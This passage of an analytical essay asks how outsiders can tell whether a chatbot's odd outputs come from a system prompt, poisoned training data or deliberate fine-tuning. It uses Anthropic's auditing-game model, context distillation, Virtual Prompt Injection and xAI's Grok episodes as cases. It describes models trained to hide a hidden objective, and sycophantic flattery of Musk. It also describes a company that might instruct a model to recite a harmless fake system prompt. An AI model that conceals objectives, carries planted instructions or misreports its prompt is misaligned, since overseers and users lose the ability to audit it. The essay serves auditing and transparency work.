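Another weakness of the game is that one hidden objective may be much easier to uncover than another. Some investigators of the original model had it write the user's next message, because it had been trained to hide its objective only when writing as the assistant. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the experiment with an open Llama model. They cite figures showing that this trick worked on the original model in 1.2% of samples, and that having it continue a text about "the assistant" worked in 11.4%. Both tricks almost never worked on their own model after they trained it to resist questioning.

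Sheshadri and colleagues had more success when they looked inside the model. One feature became active when the model added a needless decimal place, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, which suggests that a common mechanism produced these habits. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers do not know whether finding it would have led an investigator to the objective.

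How the model acquired its objective is the most useful detail for telling poisoning from an operator's choice. The developer's researchers began by training it on artificial documents that described the biases, and some of those documents cited a study from Oxford. An outsider could have planted similar documents on the web, and the model would have learned the same things from them. An auditor who found the documents in the training data would have explained the chocolate in the recipes, but would still have needed to find out who put the documents there.

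## Why outputs alone rarely identify the cause

An outsider usually has only the chatbot's answers, and asking more questions does not always help, because different causes can produce the same answers. An auditor who finds suspicious documents in the training data can at least look up where they came from.

### Explanations that predict the same answers

Suppose an investigator has two explanations for the retailer's lead-pipe warnings. Explanation A is a line in the system prompt, and explanation B is a batch of planted training examples. No set of answers can separate them if

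P(answer | question, A) = P(answer | question, B)

for every possible answer and every question the investigator can ask. "Question" here includes whole conversations, since an investigator may argue with the chatbot or change the subject. Under this condition, Bayes' rule gives:

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(answers | A) ÷ P(answers | B) = old odds × 1

A million answers would then leave the investigator no better informed than before.

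The condition is demanding, because a single question on which A and B differ is enough to break it. How quickly the answers to that question separate the two explanations depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(A ‖ B) = sum over all answers of P(answer | A) × log [P(answer | A) ÷ P(answer | B)]

This is the average amount that one answer adds to the log odds when A is true. It is zero only if A and B predict exactly the same probabilities. If it is 0.01, the investigator needs about 300 answers to get from even odds to 20 to 1, because log 20 ≈ 3 and 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300. If it is 0.0001, the investigator needs about 30,000.

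The calculation also requires both sets of probabilities. Getting them normally requires a working copy of the chatbot for each explanation, and outsiders seldom have even one.

Developers have a technique for making prompting and training produce closely matching outputs, even though the two mechanisms are very different.

### Context distillation

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced context distillation to make a model behave as it would with a particular prompt, but without needing the prompt. The team at Anthropic had written a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt improved the models' behaviour, but it took up space in the input and used computing power every time.

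They trained the new model to minimise this loss:

L(θ) = D(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Training can make a new model behave without a prompt as the original model does with it. The original model is given the prompt followed by a text from a large collection, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The new model is given the same text without the prompt, and training adjusts its weights until its probabilities match the original's. The training loss is the same divergence that measures how much an investigator learns from an answer, so the better the training works, the less they can learn from the answers about whether a prompt is present.

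Context distillation aims to copy the effect of having just read a prompt, which differs from fine-tuning a model on the prompt's words. Askell and colleagues give the example of a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its input predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on the list will continue the count only if somebody starts it.

The larger distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on an automated measure of toxic language. Contractors who chatted with both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which the researchers call weak evidence that distillation had made the model slightly worse. An experimenter would need about 2,200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference that small.

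Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, describe a more general version with a "teacher" and a "student" that start out as the same model. Training maximises the average of:

log P_student(f(y) | T_student(x)), where the teacher writes y in response to T_teacher(x)

Here x is a task, such as a review to classify. T_teacher adds detailed instructions to it, while T_student adds little or nothing. The function f keeps only the final answer from the teacher's output y, so the student learns to give that answer without seeing the instructions or any intermediate steps.

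The researchers tested this on ten language tasks with a model of 11 billion weights, scoring how closely its outputs matched reference answers. With the instructions, the teacher scored 43.4. Without them, the student scored 9.0 before distillation, because nothing else specified the task, and 34.7 afterwards. Distillation therefore closed (34.7 − 9.0) ÷ (43.4 − 9.0) = 75% of the gap.

The retailer's supplier could do the same with the line "Always mention our lead-pipe replacement service." It would collect answers written with the line in the system prompt, then train the model to give those answers without it. Virtual Prompt Injection, the attack that slanted Alpaca's answers about Joe Biden, uses nearly the same procedure to poison a model. If the training questions included requests for the system prompt, the model should even learn to recite the line when it is no longer in the input.

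### Limits of the argument

Distillation can attach an instruction to an unintended cue, which an investigator might notice by asking unusual questions. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues taught a student to link each of four tasks to a number, then shuffled the numbers and taught it again. When they trained each number only with its own kind of text, the student scored 68% with the right number but also 61% with the wrong one, because it had learned to recognise the text and was largely ignoring the number. Mixing the texts reduced its score with the wrong number to 16%.

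To identify the cause of a chatbot's odd outputs, an investigator has to consider every possible wording of the prompt and every possible training set. If a suspected line in the prompt would produce more mentions of lead pipes than the chatbot makes, a slightly weaker line may still fit, so ruling out one prompt is much easier than ruling out all of them.

Evidence beyond the text of the outputs is more useful. Two chatbots may give the same answers but differ in when the behaviour began, which products show it and how quickly the operator can remove it. Guzdial's argument about Grok relied partly on this kind of evidence.

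This evidence depends on what people are likely to do, though. A company could distil a line into new weights over several weeks, release them in one product on the day of a news story, and restore the old weights that evening. Hardly anyone would go to that trouble when a prompt edit takes a minute. Timing is therefore good evidence against an accident in training, but much weaker evidence against deliberate training by someone who wants to disguise the cause.

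### From the mechanism to the author

A model processes the words in its prompt or training data, and the identity of the person who supplied them has no separate effect:

P(answer | text, author) = P(answer | text)

The answers can therefore provide evidence about the author only by providing evidence about the text:

P(author | answers) = sum over possible texts of P(author | text) × P(text | answers)

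Even an investigator who knows the exact text still has to estimate how likely each possible author is, given that text. An article about lead pipes may read the same whether a rival planted it or an engineer carelessly chose it.

The May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt shows the same problem. If xAI's account is correct, someone used the operator's access to make the edit but bypassed review, so it was neither outside poisoning nor company policy. That account still does not establish whose wishes the edit served.

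Commenters on the blog of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, drew opposite conclusions from the subject of Grok's answers. One argued that a disgruntled employee who wanted to embarrass Musk would naturally choose South Africa. Another replied that Musk would have gained a lot by exposing such a person, so xAI's failure to name anyone suggested that no such employee existed. Both arguments are plausible, and neither depends on anything in Grok's answers except their subject.

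People who agree on the mechanism can still disagree about the intent behind it. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, Renée DiResta compares Grok with Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 drew Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazis. Users who specifically asked for male popes still got a more diverse selection, which suggested that something between the request and the picture was overriding their instructions. DiResta thinks Google was trying to avoid stereotypes, such as pictures of lawyers who are all men. Musk called the same pictures evidence of "racist, anti-civilizational programming".

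### The operator's explanation as evidence

The operator has logs that could answer many of these questions, but it also has reasons to prefer some answers. How much to trust its explanation depends on how likely the operator would be to give that explanation if it were false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would blame users' trick questions 80% of the time when they were the cause and 40% of the time when the cause was an internal change. A statement blaming users would then only double the odds that trick questions were the cause. If the company would admit to a staff edit 50% of the time when there had been one and 2% of the time when there had not, an admission would multiply the odds of an edit by 25. A statement blaming a lone employee is evidence of intermediate strength, because it admits that the company's controls failed but clears senior staff.

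xAI and its executives gave a different explanation for each of Grok's main failures in 2025:

| Month | What Grok did | Explanation | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignored sources critical of Musk and Trump | An employee hired from OpenAI added a line without approval | The line, but not who added it |
| May | Raised "white genocide" in unrelated replies | Someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt | The replies, but not the text of the change or its author |
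| July | Posted antisemitic replies | A software update restored old instructions | The lines xAI quoted, but not how they returned |
| July | Searched for Musk's views | The model tried to align itself with the company | The searches and xAI's changes to the prompt |
| November | Praised Musk extravagantly | Users manipulated it with "adversarial prompting" | The questions and answers, until many posts disappeared |

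xAI conceded a problem with a prompt in three of the five cases, which makes those explanations more credible. It never attributed the outputs to a management decision. These explanations are consistent with either an honest company that had poor controls or a company protecting its leadership.

The November explanation is the least convincing. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, Grok claimed Musk was fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. It also said it would have picked him over the quarterback Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft. Salon (2025) reports that the questions soon became vulgar and ludicrous. Musk then wrote that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me".

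Musk had a point that some of the questions were adversarial. Once users discovered Grok's habit of favoring him, they competed to get the silliest answer, and the silliest answers spread furthest. But Grok also named Musk when someone asked, "who is the single greatest person in modern history". That question has no trick in it, and Musk did not explain how it could count as adversarial. Engadget reports that xAI answered its questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

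Comparing Grok's public and private versions gives stronger evidence against Musk's explanation. When a journalist asked the private chatbot to compare Musk with LeBron James, it replied that James had "a significantly better physique", according to The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird*. If the question alone had caused the flattery, both versions should have produced it. But this was a single question, and the two versions may have used different models.

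The available evidence doesn't establish the cause. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* describes Grok as "seemingly" reprogrammed to praise Musk. Another possible cause is Grok 4.1, a new model xAI released on 17 November, a few days before the flattery attracted attention. Gizmodo reports that xAI's announcement emphasised how likeable the model's writing was and that the model led a ranking based on which of two answers users prefer. Training a model to win such votes can make it flatter users, as happened with GPT-4o, but it is less obvious why this training would make a model flatter Musk.

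The timing does not identify the cause either, because xAI also updated Grok's published prompts on about 17 November. The additions included an instruction not to base answers on beliefs stated by Musk or xAI, much like one xAI had used in July. The Verge found nothing in the prompts that clearly explained the praise. The added instruction looks more like an attempt to suppress deference to Musk than a cause of it.

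### What xAI's published prompts can show

After the May episode, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a survey of eight companies, found that the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published none for their leading systems.

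By November 2025, xAI's repository included prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and the "Grok Explain" feature. It also included text that xAI adds before developers' own prompts when they use Grok through the API. An investigator who tries to reproduce the bot on X by sending its published prompt to the API would therefore be testing a different input from the one the bot receives.

*xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that xAI added lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims to its GitHub repository at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on a Sunday in July 2025. Outsiders could hardly have dated the edit to the minute without the repository. But xAI might have made other changes privately, the article warns. Grok may also have started using the new text at a different time from when it appeared on GitHub.

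Later that month, xAI explained why Grok 4 had searched for Musk's views and said it had changed the prompt. Willison linked to the matching edits, and xAI later added the words "even when asked" to one of them. The edits confirmed that xAI had changed the prompt, but not that its explanation of the cause was correct.

The repository was also incomplete, since it lacked a line that xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies. xAI's GitHub page shows that the prompts are written in Jinja, a template language in which software fills in blanks and can include or omit whole passages. A template alone therefore doesn't show exactly what text the model received.

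SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a third-party listing, still showed the repository as public about a year after xAI created it. The listing doesn't establish whether xAI has kept the repository up to date through its 2026 models, or whether the files match the live service.

It is hard to prove that a chatbot is running the prompt its company published. As a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog explained, a company could publish a harmless prompt, use a different one, and instruct the model to recite the harmless version when asked. An outsider could compare the live answers with those of the same model running the published prompt, as in Prompt Detective. But that comparison would require the same weights, search results and filters, and it could still miss a subtle instruction about a rare subject.

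Even a refusal to show a prompt can have several explanations. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison describes a user who asked Grok for its prompt and got a message that Grok was unable to show it. When the user asked whether its instructions forbade this, Grok answered "Yes". Willison initially took this for a deliberate restriction, which would have contradicted a post in which Babuschkin wrote that xAI did not protect its prompts. Another user then found evidence that the website was failing to display certain formatting marks in the prompt. Willison also raised the possibility that Grok Heavy was searching for the prompt of ordinary Grok 4 and presenting that, and he concluded that outsiders could not be sure.

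### Disclosure, signed logs and audits

DiResta proposes that companies publish their system prompts with a version history, keep audit trails for outputs, and disclose changes they make to a model's behaviour after training, including those made in response to a news cycle, a regulator's inquiry or an executive's decision. She welcomed xAI's promise to publish its prompts but warned that it might be "transparency theater" that would end if it embarrassed Musk.

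DiResta's proposals would help with different causes. A version history would show whether someone had edited the prompt, while a disclosure rule would apply to a topic that staff had trained into the weights. She does not describe the audit trails in detail, but a full request log would show whether a planted web page had reached the model.

A company could still alter its records after a scandal. A signed deployment log would make this much harder. Each time the service changes, software records the new prompt, the version of the weights, the time and the account responsible, then calculates:

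code for this entry = H(code for the previous entry, this entry)

H is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code. Finding different data with the same code is practically impossible. The company signs each code with a private key and publishes it immediately, while keeping the entry secret. If somebody later rewrites Tuesday's entry, it will no longer match the published code, and neither will any entry after it. Each entry should include a random string, so that outsiders cannot identify a short prompt by guessing its text and checking the code.

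GitHub repositories already use a similar chain of codes, so anyone with an old copy of xAI's prompts could detect a rewritten history. But this protects only the files that xAI publishes. A deployment log can also omit prompts unless the software that sends them to the model writes the entries, and somebody independent checks that it does.

The company could attach a code for the complete input to every answer. An auditor could then compare the codes on 300 randomly chosen answers with the company's log. If they all matched, the rule of three would put the true rate of mismatches below about 1%. But the sample could still miss a group of mismatches that all occurred during one afternoon.

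Independent auditors could also examine prompts and weights that a company does not want to publish. Inside access seemed to help the teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, but a company running a commercial service might choose and pay its auditors, and it would decide what to show them unless a contract or law required otherwise. An annual inspection would probably miss an edit that lasted a few hours, so auditors would also need a continuous log. Even then, they might find the account that made the edit but never learn that a manager had asked for it in person.

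In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Measure 7.1 of the safety chapter of the EU's AI Code of Practice comes closest to a legal duty. Companies that sign the code agree to report how they intend a model to operate, including its principles, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. But the code is voluntary. The measure also does not require a dated history of every edit or a record of who made it, so a company could comply fully and still leave the public unable to investigate a chatbot's sudden fixation.

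### Secrecy and security

Companies have commercial reasons to keep prompts secret, since a rival could copy months of work. That is a weak reason to hide an instruction about farm murders, which has no obvious commercial value. xAI and Anthropic publish many of their prompts even though they compete with companies that do not. But Anthropic leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, and an instruction could go unnoticed in any omitted section.

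Security is a better objection. If a prompt lists the tricks a chatbot should resist, attackers can learn from the published version which ones the company knows about. The usual reply is that a defence should not depend on secrecy, particularly when users can often extract the prompt anyway. This is persuasive for prompts but less so for filters against poisoned pages, because a propaganda network could test its articles against an operator's exact rules if they were published. A reasonable compromise for such details would be to publish a signed log after a delay, or to give access only to auditors.

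Audit trails also raise a privacy problem because they contain users' conversations. Companies could give users the records of their own conversations and show auditors only a sample with the names removed. They could also delete the records quickly, but the evidence might be gone before anyone noticed a chatbot's fixation.

Publishing prompts could also encourage companies to train controversial instructions into the model's weights instead, where nobody could read them. This would at least be slower than editing a prompt, and it would leave training records for an auditor to find. DiResta's proposal to disclose changes made after training is meant for cases like this, but without access to those records, outsiders would have to trust the company to report the changes.
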